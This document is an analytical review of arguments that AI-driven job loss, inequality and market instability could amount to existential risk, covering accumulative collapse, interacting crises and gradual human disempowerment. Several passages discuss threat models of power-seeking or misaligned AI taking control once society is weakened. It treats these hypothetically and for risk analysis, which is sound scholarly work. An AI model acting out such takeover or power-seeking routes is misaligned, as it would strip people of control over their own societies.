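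The equation leaves out how a local failure becomes a global one. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Shahar Avin and co-authors, includes this step, and Liu and colleagues quote it in support of studying how critical systems and threats interact. The paper describes a scenario by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention or mitigation that let it happen. Classifying an AI-driven slump this way would mean identifying all three. The slump might damage the payment system or the food supply. Even terrible unemployment in one country would become a global collapse only if the damage spread, perhaps through bank lending, trade, or thousands of companies' reliance on the same few AI models.

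None of this is evidence that small shocks bring down whole civilisations. The historical studies behind the sandcastle image concern particular societies, most of them far less connected than today's. Global connections can spread a failure further, but they also let unaffected regions send help.

### The objection to lost potential

Cremer and Kemp object to the leading definitions of existential risk. They argue that these definitions all treat the loss of future value as the tragedy, and so depend on a particular view of what is valuable. They trace that view to transhumanism (the belief in using technology to move beyond present human nature), total utilitarianism (the aim of maximising the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism. They think few people hold all three.

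Their best example is a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme this is permanent stagnation, which counts as an existential catastrophe, as extinction by nuclear war does. The same would be true if voters everywhere permanently banned labour-saving AI to protect their jobs and technology levelled off, even though most of those voters might regard the result as a success. This is a strong objection to defining potential by technological maturity.

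Ord's definition is harder to attack in this way because he doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level and then decide what its potential is during a long period of reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of what it is. They grant that almost everyone would want to avoid certain futures, including extinction. They expect much more disagreement about futures other than extinction, and lasting exclusion is one of these.

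They also complain that the definitions are too vague for rigorous risk assessment. The definitions do not specify how much potential humanity must lose or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's 90% and 50% figures show that a researcher can at least choose thresholds and state them. She does not consider the remaining vagueness a fault, because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague.

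Cremer and Kemp also criticize the distinction between direct risks and risk factors. They say that researchers do not understand society well enough to draw it, since they struggle to forecast economic output even a year ahead. The distinction affects funding because, they argue, Bostrom's view could plausibly lead to work on catastrophes that humanity would survive being dismissed as "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". They would ask how much something raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible route, instead of whether it is an existential risk.

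To keep facts and values apart, Cremer and Kemp propose four fields of study:

- extinction ethics, on whether and why human extinction would be bad;
- existential ethics, on which forms of society are good or bad;
- catastrophic risk, on what makes global catastrophes more likely;
- extinction risk, on what makes human extinction more likely.

The separation would prevent some confusion. Ord's estimate of one in six covers all existential catastrophes, including dystopias, but Cremer and Kemp report that journalists repeatedly present it as the chance of extinction. The separation would also let an economist estimate the probability of a world depression without first deciding what humanity's long-term potential is.

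### Why most researchers keep a test of permanence

Defenders of the standard definitions can answer that, without a test of permanence, almost any serious problem could be called existential. Unemployment, inflation and bad harvests all weaken societies, and a long enough chain of events could link any of them to disaster. Liu and colleagues say they hope to raise some "mundane considerations" in politics and economics to the level of existential risks. If every weakness counted as existential, the term would no longer help anyone decide which ones to prioritize.

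Greaves gives the example of helping a stranger across the road, which could change which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards. If existential catastrophes are defined only by their eventual effects, the good deed would be one. One remedy is to require a causal link that is reasonably predictable, or that would survive small changes in the circumstances. The same requirement is reasonable for economic disruption, where a route from job losses to collapse should hold under a range of assumptions and not depend on one unlucky sequence of events.

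The permanence test is partly a choice about where to direct attention, and it does not imply that temporary harms are always smaller. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, with the world returning to normal by 2200. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, even though it is temporary. She suggests excluding this case because it is unrealistic and the dangers that worry researchers in practice would depress human welfare for the entire future.

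The reply works better against loose uses of the vulnerability approach than against the approach itself. Liu and colleagues keep Bostrom's outcomes, so they can require any proposed chain of failures to end in irreversible loss. Cremer and Kemp also keep an irreversible endpoint, since extinction is permanent. But many ordinary problems contribute a little to extinction, so asking how much something contributes helps only if someone can estimate the amount. Cremer and Kemp would need a comparison much like Ord's formula, with its uncertain numbers.

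### Placing the four test cases

| Case | Bostrom (2013) | Ord | Liu and colleagues | Cremer and Kemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard transition | Not existential | Possible risk factor | A source of distrust and weaker cooperation | Of interest if it makes catastrophe or extinction more likely |
| World depression | Not existential | Risk factor if it raises other risks | A result of old weaknesses and a source of new ones | Global catastrophe with an uncertain effect on extinction risk |
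| Global collapse | Permanent stagnation if civilisation never recovers | Unrecoverable collapse on the same condition | Possibly existential, even if a small shock began it | Global catastrophe; may raise extinction risk |
| Lasting exclusion | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if technology levels off | Unrecoverable dystopia if conditions are terrible enough | A possible existential outcome reached slowly | A matter for existential ethics first |

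The approaches agree most about the hard transition and the world depression. Liu and colleagues would still pay more attention to the state of society before the shock, because a depression does more damage where institutions are already weak.

Researchers disagree more sharply about a global collapse whose survivors settle into a stable farming life and never industrialise again. This outcome is existential under Bostrom's classes. Ord's collapse type may not cover it, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality have reason to abhor a future without industry. Whether the collapse counted as existential would then depend on what one thought of the life that followed it.

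Bostrom's label for lasting exclusion can depend on what the rulers do with technology. The result is permanent stagnation if they let research stop because they already have all they want, but it may be a flawed realisation if they continue to technological maturity. Ord's dystopia requires a terrible form of civilisation, and one with a comfortable but powerless majority might not qualify. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers begin by specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. A world of powerless and destitute people would surely qualify, but people who value welfare and people who value self-government could still disagree about a world of powerless but well-fed people.

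## The argument that accumulating AI disruption could end in collapse

Liu and colleagues hold that minor shocks could bring down a society that was already weak enough, but they say little about how AI might do this. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea into a full hypothesis and illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. This is probably the most detailed argument linking job losses and unstable markets to an unrecoverable collapse, so it matters whether Kasirzadeh can explain why civilisation would fail to rebuild.

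### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes one abruptly. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates people in pursuit of that goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

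Kasirzadeh thinks that enough social harms, such as disinformation and job loss, could add up to an existential one. She argues against a common habit of treating such harms as separate from existential risk. In a 2023 interview with CNN, for example, Hinton said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

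Other writers use her term more loosely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to harm that builds up as people use AI systems again and again, and treats this as something separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires an unrecoverable collapse at the end, and it reaches that point in six steps:

1. Different AI systems cause local disruption, such as layoffs in one industry.
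2. The disruption spreads through linked economic, political and military systems. Each group of AI systems affects only some institutions, whereas a superintelligence could reach nearly all of them.
3. Disruptions from different sources amplify one another.
4. Society loses its capacity for self-correction, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair.
5. A trigger arrives, which may be quite modest.
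6. Failures cascade from one system to the next, and civilisation collapses for good.

Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, provided that society becomes more fragile overall.

Amplification alone would not produce a collapse. Suppose that every disruption causes a further one that is *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total is the original disruption divided by (1 − *r*), which is twice the original when *r* is 0.5 and ten times when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. The fourth step is in effect the claim that *r* rises as institutions weaken and eventually passes 1. Kasirzadeh does not estimate any such ratio.

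### The comparison with greenhouse gases

Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change. A typical car emits a few tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, out of roughly 40 billion tonnes worldwide. No single car measurably changes the temperature, but all these emissions together change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. She makes a similar point about nuclear arsenals, where each additional weapon slightly raises the danger of war.

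The comparison is a good answer to the argument that AI is safe because no single AI product could end civilisation, but it does not show that AI's harms accumulate as emissions do. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from, so scientists can measure the total. Social harms have no common unit, and people can undo some of them. A worker who loses a job in March may have another by October, and ten million layoffs spread over twenty years may do less lasting damage than the same number in one year. AI's harms would accumulate only if they appeared faster than people could repair them.

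### The economy in the 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh calls her scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the economic part, companies adopt AI rapidly from the late 2020s, and by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Few new jobs replace them, because AI systems even maintain and improve themselves. Universal basic income falls short because of political constraints and because corporations resist the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

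The world economy has also split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one, with separate technology and financial systems. Rival digital currencies weaken the dollar, governments enforce sanctions automatically, and smaller countries must join a bloc or risk isolation. AI trading systems react to one another so quickly that they can destabilise markets in ways nobody intended.

Civilisation withstands all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents begins the collapse. The blackouts crash the financial markets and set off riots, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems then fail in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

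Economic disruption makes the attack more damaging because the attack hits markets that are already unstable. But Kasirzadeh does not explain what the lost jobs contribute to the final sequence, and blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even if no one had lost a job. In Ord's terms, economic disruption is a risk factor here, alongside the other harms in the acronym. The scenario does not support the claim that it could cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

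### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or ruling out recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives this premise some support, arguing that AI is particularly vulnerable to cascading failures when many applications depend on the same general-purpose models. It also gives the hypothetical example of AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on, where a single fault could have much wider effects.

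Her reply works against the view that any collapse would stay local. If every region failed at once, no unaffected neighbour could send help, so recovery would be harder. But a failure can spread everywhere without being permanent. The COVID-19 pandemic reached almost every country within months, yet world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

The 2040 scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, which leaves open whether the survivors rebuild. Bostrom asked anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would fail, and Kasirzadeh does not do so. She could argue that people had lost essential skills after years of relying on automation, or that the wars involved the engineered pathogens she mentions earlier in the scenario. But AI systems need electricity and working data centres, so a deep and lasting collapse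 would shut down the automated trading and disinformation that had helped to cause it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this gap matters. Suppose that an attack on this scale has a 10% chance of happening, and that it would cause global collapse 1% of the time in a healthy society and 20% of the time in a weakened one. The weakening then adds 1.9 percentage points to the probability of global collapse. This adds 0.19 points to existential risk if civilisation fails to rebuild after one collapse in ten, but only 0.0019 points if it fails to rebuild after one in a thousand. Kasirzadeh's argument is mostly about how weakening a society makes collapse more likely, and she says very little about the chance of rebuilding.

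She also considers the objection that the model is useless for assessing risk because nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks this complexity is an advantage because it reflects AI's effects more realistically than the paperclip story does. She proposes that a network of specialised bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system, and that researchers simulate how the harms interact. These plans are sensible, but she leaves the critical thresholds to later work and acknowledges that researchers have yet to identify the warning signs that society is close to one. Until someone builds and tests such simulations, the hypothesis will be hard to refute because it involves so many interacting harms.

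Kasirzadeh briefly mentions a weaker version of her view, accumulative AI *catastrophic* risk. Her argument supports this version better, since a global catastrophe does not have to be permanent.

### Bales on interacting crises

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) gives a related account with less drastic assumptions about the future. He assumes that over the coming decades many governments and companies will continue to share power, that change will be slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI system will pursue a goal without limit, as the paperclip maker does. He then claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact and do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

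His list of harms includes unemployment and concentrated wealth. He accepts that AI may eventually create enough new work to replace what it destroys, but points out that unemployment could still rise while people learn the necessary skills. He also expects some developing countries to suffer badly, because their economies rely on demand for their labour.

His main addition is an account of how such harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with its other problems:

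- Inequality can break the social contract. Bales draws here on books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people seek a place in the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of an alienated public.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 at times left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else.
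- Rich people can shield themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to use their influence to fix the underlying problem.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

These mechanisms make Kasirzadeh's fourth step more concrete, and researchers can look for each of them in existing societies. The broken social contract and the insulated rich also connect that step directly to the economy.

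Bales then describes three ways interacting crises could lead to a permanent loss. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power and keep it. AI systems might come to make most of society's important decisions, much as Kulveit and co-authors describe. Or a power-seeking AI system might succeed because society was too disorganised to stop it.

None of these routes is a collapse of civilisation. In each one, somebody or some AI system keeps power, which is a clearer reason for the harm to last than Kasirzadeh gives for a failure to rebuild. Bales's argument therefore supports lasting exclusion more than global collapse. He mentions only in a note that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

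Bales calls all three routes speculative and claims only that they deserve further study. He compares his method to the way NASA staff consider how a space mission might fail. He therefore sets aside AI's benefits and most interactions that would reduce harm, though he mentions one, in which dramatic AI accidents lead to careful regulation. The method is a reasonable way to identify what might go wrong, but it cannot show how likely that is.

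### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that leaving out such interactions makes gradual scenarios implausible. He focuses on the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and co-authors. He says they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and ignore negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does.

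Jedlička expects people who feel threatened by AI to organise against it, as English textile workers did against power looms. He cites early signs such as hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data, and industrial action by American screenwriters who wanted rules to protect them from AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could form an opposing bloc. He therefore thinks open conflict is more plausible than a smooth slide into disaster.

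Expectations can also change the outcome. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, widespread fear of superhuman AI could lead people to restrict AI before it had the abilities they feared, which might help prevent the predicted disaster. Jedlička calls social upheaval caused by the expected arrival of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

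He also objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union's worker protections and social insurance may absorb job losses better than American institutions would, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly. If he is right, a disruption that overwhelmed one government might leave others able to help it recover.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis assumes that negative feedback exists, because it describes a society losing its capacity for self-correction. She also writes about finding the point beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process, and her scenario includes protesters and rival blocs.

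However, Jedlička is right about the role they play. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens who resist surveillance provoke more of it, and rioters deepen the crisis. She does not distinguish between countries by how many jobs they lose or how well they support the unemployed. In her scenario for 2040, nobody wins a strike or passes an effective law.

Jedlička concedes that if governments suppress unrest, the existing order may emerge stronger and change may be delayed for decades. He grants that societies have often corrected themselves, but warns against relying on this because we are looking back as survivors. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt broke out. He does not estimate how often resistance succeeds, so he shows that these scenarios are incomplete, but not how far their probability should fall.

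### Unrest as a brake on AI

Economic disruption could even reduce other AI risks. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue that anger over lost jobs might produce an international ban on advanced AI research. They are responding to a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents to win support for such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would win that support, because there might be no serious warning before the disaster itself, and companies could dismiss smaller accidents as fixable technical faults.

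Mass job loss is harder to dismiss. Labour unions can coordinate across borders, and small business owners might join them if AI threatened their income too. A movement that froze AI development to protect jobs would also reduce the danger from systems powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.

Mass unemployment would then contribute negatively in Ord's formula, provided that the ban removed more danger than the unemployment added elsewhere. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the contribution could also be positive. Unemployment among highly educated people might increase the number able and willing to use AI for atrocities. It might bring authoritarian governments to power, and they would be less likely to cooperate on a ban. Rising tension between countries could also increase the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Sterri and Skjelbred think the strategy needs enough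 automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, and they give no way to measure that point.

The ban might also come too late, because a company can build a dangerous model before businesses have used AI to replace many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will want profitable products along the way because AI development is expensive, so rapid automation may well come before the most dangerous systems. This is plausible, but investors might keep funding development on expected profits alone, or a company might make money from AI products that replace few workers.

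### What a defender can answer

The strategy depends on a sudden shock. The best reply for Kasirzadeh's defenders is that if the disruption is slow enough, the revolt that might have stopped it never happens. Kasirzadeh likens accumulative risk to a frog in slowly heating water, and Sterri and Skjelbred expect gradual job losses to produce much less resistance. Some workers find new jobs, politicians calm others with small concessions, and many of the rest blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

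Her own numbers weaken this reply. In her scenario, nearly 40% of jobs disappear between the late 2020s and 2040, or more than three percentage points a year, and she says this left workers too little time to adapt. That looks much more like the shock that Sterri and Skjelbred think would unite workers. A defender could assume slower job losses, but then governments and workers would have more time to adjust.

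Even successful resistance might not remove the accumulative risk. If advanced research were banned, companies could still automate jobs with existing AI systems, and governments could still use them for surveillance. A ban would do more to reduce the decisive risk. A long conflict between AI's supporters and opponents could also exhaust the institutions that Bales worries about, so the conflict that Jedlička says is missing might make a collapse more likely. Differences between countries would offer little protection if a nuclear war or a simultaneous attack on several continents triggered the collapse.

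Defenders can add that the accumulative hypothesis is only about what could happen. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. But the two could be equally plausible and both very unlikely, and a government cannot use her argument to work out how much to spend on either.

The argument is still weakest at its last step, the claim that the survivors of a collapse would fail to rebuild. A defender who cannot explain why they would fail could follow Bales in dropping the claim of collapse and argue instead that the harm would last because those who gained power would keep it.

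## The argument that people could lose their influence for good without a collapse

Bales's interacting crises can end with somebody in power who never gives it up. In the conference paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) argue that people could lose power for good without any such crisis. Their argument requires no cyberattack, war or AI system plotting a takeover. It also avoids the weakest step in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which is that survivors fail to rebuild. But its defenders have to explain why billions of people in a wealthy, working civilisation could never win back their influence.

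### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit and co-authors give two reasons why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have. People deliberately exert some control over these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems have always needed people to run. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even leaders who don't care about people therefore have reason to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content.

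AI could remove that reason in five steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Companies and governments adopt it, because those that hold back fall behind their rivals.
3. They depend less on people's labour, taxes and consent, so they have less reason to serve people's interests.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
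5. People can no longer change the direction of society, and never regain the ability.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI and its profits multiply. It spends some of the money lobbying for lower taxes and some on AI-generated media that turns voters against the taxes. Its former employees have less money to campaign with, and the government has less reason to listen to them because it now relies on the company for revenue. When the government cuts the company's taxes, the company has even more to spend.

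Culture could also become more harmful to people. Until now, customs and ideas could last only if they kept people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once AI does the work, ideas that are bad for people could spread without weakening the economy that supports them. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical forum response, considers this a great point.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this loss of influence might happen inside a government. Public debate driven by outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. They keep their votes and formal authority but lose real power. Governments could interrupt this process at several points, for example by preserving those skills. Regulators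 still require airline pilots to practise flying by hand, even though airlines rely heavily on autopilots.

### Why the outcome could be existential while output rises

Output is the market value of what an economy produces, regardless of who receives the income. If output grew tenfold while wages fell from 60% of it to 3%, total wages would halve. AI-run companies could keep growing by selling chips, energy and robots to one another, with few human customers.

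Kulveit and co-authors think this could even end in extinction, because people need land, energy and food, and an economy that no longer served them might put those resources to other uses. But the argument doesn't depend on extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

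Whether such a loss would be existential depends partly on whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include conscious AI systems. If such systems took over and flourished, much of the future's value might survive the loss of human control. Some critics of the hypothesis therefore think the morally important distinction is between minds that can feel and those that cannot, rather than between humans and AI. People who think human self-government is a large part of what makes the future valuable will reject this argument, as will those who doubt that the AI systems in charge would feel anything.

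### The intelligence curse and the record of oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful people and institutions look after everyone else because ordinary people bring in money and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. AI that replaced human labour would remove the first reason and might weaken the second. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

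Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI should keep improving. Oil states also need people to staff their ministries and armies, but AI could eventually do that work. In the best case, they expect something like a much richer but more static Norway, where everyone lives well but only people who already own capital can affect the wider world. In a worse case, the owners become a permanent aristocracy, and in the worst, humanity dies out.

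The record of resource-rich states supports only part of the comparison. Drago and Laine's own figures include two pairs of countries with similar resource income and opposite results.

| Country | Resource income | Living conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% of state revenue | A national fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | About a third of state revenue | An estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
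| Oman | Slightly over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Broadly the same as Oman | Infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 births to 109 |

Resource money alone did not decide how these people lived. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth consecutive year.

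Oman is a harder case for Drago and Laine, because its people prospered under an autocrat. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists whose work they use, explain the difference by arguing that rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine answer that such rulers can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make uprisings hopeless, which would remove this reason to provide welfare.

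Norway is also weaker evidence than either side would like. Drago and Laine list it among states that get most of their earnings from resources, but by their own figures about 70% of its government's revenue comes from other sources. Norway still needs its people to work, as does every other oil state to some extent, so none of them is evidence of what happens when a state can do without its population.

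AI also differs from oil in ways that could weaken the resource curse. Whoever owns an oil field can live off it for decades, but a company with the best AI model must keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition drove down the price of AI, AI companies might earn no large, lasting profits. The gains could then go to customers, though people without an income could buy little. Much of the rest could go to the owners of land, energy and data centres, so competition might change who becomes rich without helping most people.

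### Whether AI would replace nearly all human labour

Both arguments depend on AI replacing almost all human labour, because people who do even a small share of essential work can have a lot of leverage. A few thousand dockworkers, for example, can close a country's ports. The usual objection is that some jobs will survive because customers want a person to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher to watch over their children.

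Drago and Laine reply that even if parents want a human teacher, there may be no money to pay one. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers later produce wealth and pay taxes, and that return disappears if AI does the work. But parents could pay for teachers themselves if they owned shares in AI companies or received a generous basic income. The reply therefore depends on a separate premise, that people have already lost other sources of income.

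A better reply is that the surviving jobs would protect only the people who held them. If dockworkers were the only people whose work still mattered, they could threaten to stop trade to bargain for themselves, but they might not bargain for everyone. People in such jobs would also have reason to fear the next generation of robots. Near-complete replacement is still a forecast, and wage models give widely different predictions of what would happen to workers even if it came true.

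### Whether votes and property would protect people

People do not lose the vote when they lose their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the most influential voters in many democracies. If AI made a country much richer, a majority could vote to tax the owners of the AI and share the proceeds. Courts could also act against companies that broke the law.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) develop this defence furthest in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that market economies under democratic government are the best way to navigate even the far future. They examine whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy still hold after transformative AI and the settlement of space. In their view, writers who expect value lock-in or gradual disempowerment underestimate the institutional forces that have steered liberal societies away from previously predicted crises.

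That history is real evidence, but Kulveit and co-authors can explain it too. Democracies survived those crises while they still depended on their citizens' labour, so we cannot tell from their record whether their institutions or their need for workers protected them. Drago and Laine think material incentives matter more in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that industrial societies moved towards freer arrangements, which suited industry better.

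Groups with little economic leverage are a better test of whether rights simply follow economic usefulness. Pensioners have kept their rights, and people with severe disabilities have gained legal protections in many countries. Both examples count against that view. However, both groups had the support of a working majority, many of whom expected to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether a majority without economic leverage could protect its own rights.

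Another objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AI systems faithfully do what their owners want, people still hold the power, though perhaps very few people. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their owners did not share. On this view, Kulveit and co-authors have described either a concentration of power or the familiar problem of misalignment, and neither requires a new category of risk.

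Supporters of the hypothesis reply that even if an AI system does what its developer approves of, competition between companies and states can still produce results that nobody would choose. A chief executive who disliked those results might be unable to change course without losing to a rival. This seems right, but it does not show that the situation would last, since rivals can sometimes agree to restrain themselves. The two outcomes would also be much alike for most people, who would be permanently excluded from power whether a small group of owners held it or nobody really did. The difference does affect the remedy, because limits on how much one group may control would help more against a narrow elite than against competition that nobody could leave.

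Owning property might protect people who lack political influence. Anyone with shares in a broad range of companies would gain as AI enriched those companies. But many people own no shares, and the most valuable new businesses might be private or foreign. Before industrialisation, England's landed elite owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet much of the new industrial wealth went to other people. The elite still stayed rich for a long time, so their example suggests a slow relative decline rather than ruin. Owners also depend on institutions to enforce their property rights, and a ruler who no longer needed the owners' cooperation might take their property.

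Another proposal would give every person an AI representative to advise them and argue for their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and states would have representatives too. In the essay's invented example, people start with 60% of the world's agency, and corporations and states with 20% each. AI then multiplies the total by ten, but people receive only a fifth of the new capacity because they can afford less of it. Each person could do four times as much on average, but people's combined share would fall from 60% to 24%. Personal AI would help people preserve their influence only if they got enough of it.

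### Whether the loss would be permanent

Even deep dependence on AI is not enough for an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The argument by Kulveit and co-authors requires both conditions, but most of the mechanisms they describe concern the loss of influence.

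History gives some reason to doubt that the loss would be permanent. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons let small groups of charioteers dominate ancient battlefields, until iron made it possible to arm much larger armies and power spread out again. They use the example to show that technology shapes politics, but it also shows that one technology can reverse the political effects of another. Resource booms have ended too. Nineteenth-century Peru treated its income from guano, a fertiliser, as permanent and abolished other taxes, but the income did not last.

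The best reply is that AI could control what comes after it. The charioteers could not stop the spread of iron, but a regime with superhuman AI might detect a rival technology early and suppress it, along with any movement that tried to use it. Even without such a regime, competition could make the loss hard to reverse, because a country that went back to human officials and workers might fall behind countries that did not. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* adds that stopping the use of AI systems once they exist would need even more coordination than stopping their development, since every company and government would gain by using them.

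Even so, "very hard to reverse" is far weaker than "permanent". If an excluded majority had only a 5% chance of regaining its influence in any one century, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so within a thousand years and more than a 99% chance within ten thousand, which is a short time compared with the billion years Bostrom considers. For the loss to be permanent, the chance of reversal would have to keep falling towards zero, or people would have to die out before they succeeded. A long but temporary exclusion could also do permanent harm if the rulers used up resources or settled space in ways nobody could later undo. None of the arguments here establishes any of these conditions, so Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios neglect resistance is especially relevant to this premise.

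Greaves's definition, based on expected value, is easier to meet. Someone who thought a ruinous exclusion was 70% likely to last could call it existential at her 50% threshold, but would need to justify that estimate.

A temporary rise in unemployment fails this test under either definition. In a hard transition, people still vote, employers still need most of them, and those who lose their jobs can recover their position by finding new ones. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore does not support calling such a period existential, however miserable it is. Job losses would support that label only if people were also losing the means to reverse the change, for instance because strikes no longer hurt employers or elections no longer changed policy.

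The same caution applies to evidence from individual AI users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, looks for cases in which AI leaves someone with a distorted view of reality, or with judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. It connects these cases to gradual disempowerment because teams of people and AI that worked against human values might still outcompete people working alone. But it describes the disempowerment in Kulveit and co-authors' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Someone who relies too much on a chatbot can usually stop using it, but a displaced population may not have that choice.

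Drago and Laine's policy proposals do not depend on a risk of extinction. When a commenter in the forum discussion of *the intelligence curse* pointed out that the series seemed to avoid the subject, the reply was that the case for action works for "merely catastrophic risks". This is reasonable, because a century of exclusion would be terrible even if it ended. A reader can therefore accept the proposals without accepting that the intelligence curse is an existential risk.

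### Falling labour participation as an alignment problem

*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, another forum essay, makes a case for urgency that does not depend on the loss of influence being permanent. Its author, a former hedge-fund analyst, puts the chance that AI will cause sustained unemployment of about 20% or more within twenty years at 30 to 50%. The author considers this roughly ten times as likely as a sudden AI catastrophe that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and a hundred times as likely as extinction. These personal guesses imply a 0.3 to 0.5% chance of extinction.

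The essay gives two reasons why AI safety researchers should care. The first is that a country in economic chaos would be less able to respond if an advanced AI system became dangerous, and might cut funding for safety research when it most needed that research. The second is that unemployment kills people directly. The essay relies on Harvey Brenner, who told a committee of the U.S. Congress in 1979 that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased American mortality by about 2%, or about 40,000 deaths a year. It concludes that global unemployment above 30% for more than a few years could kill more than a hundred million people.

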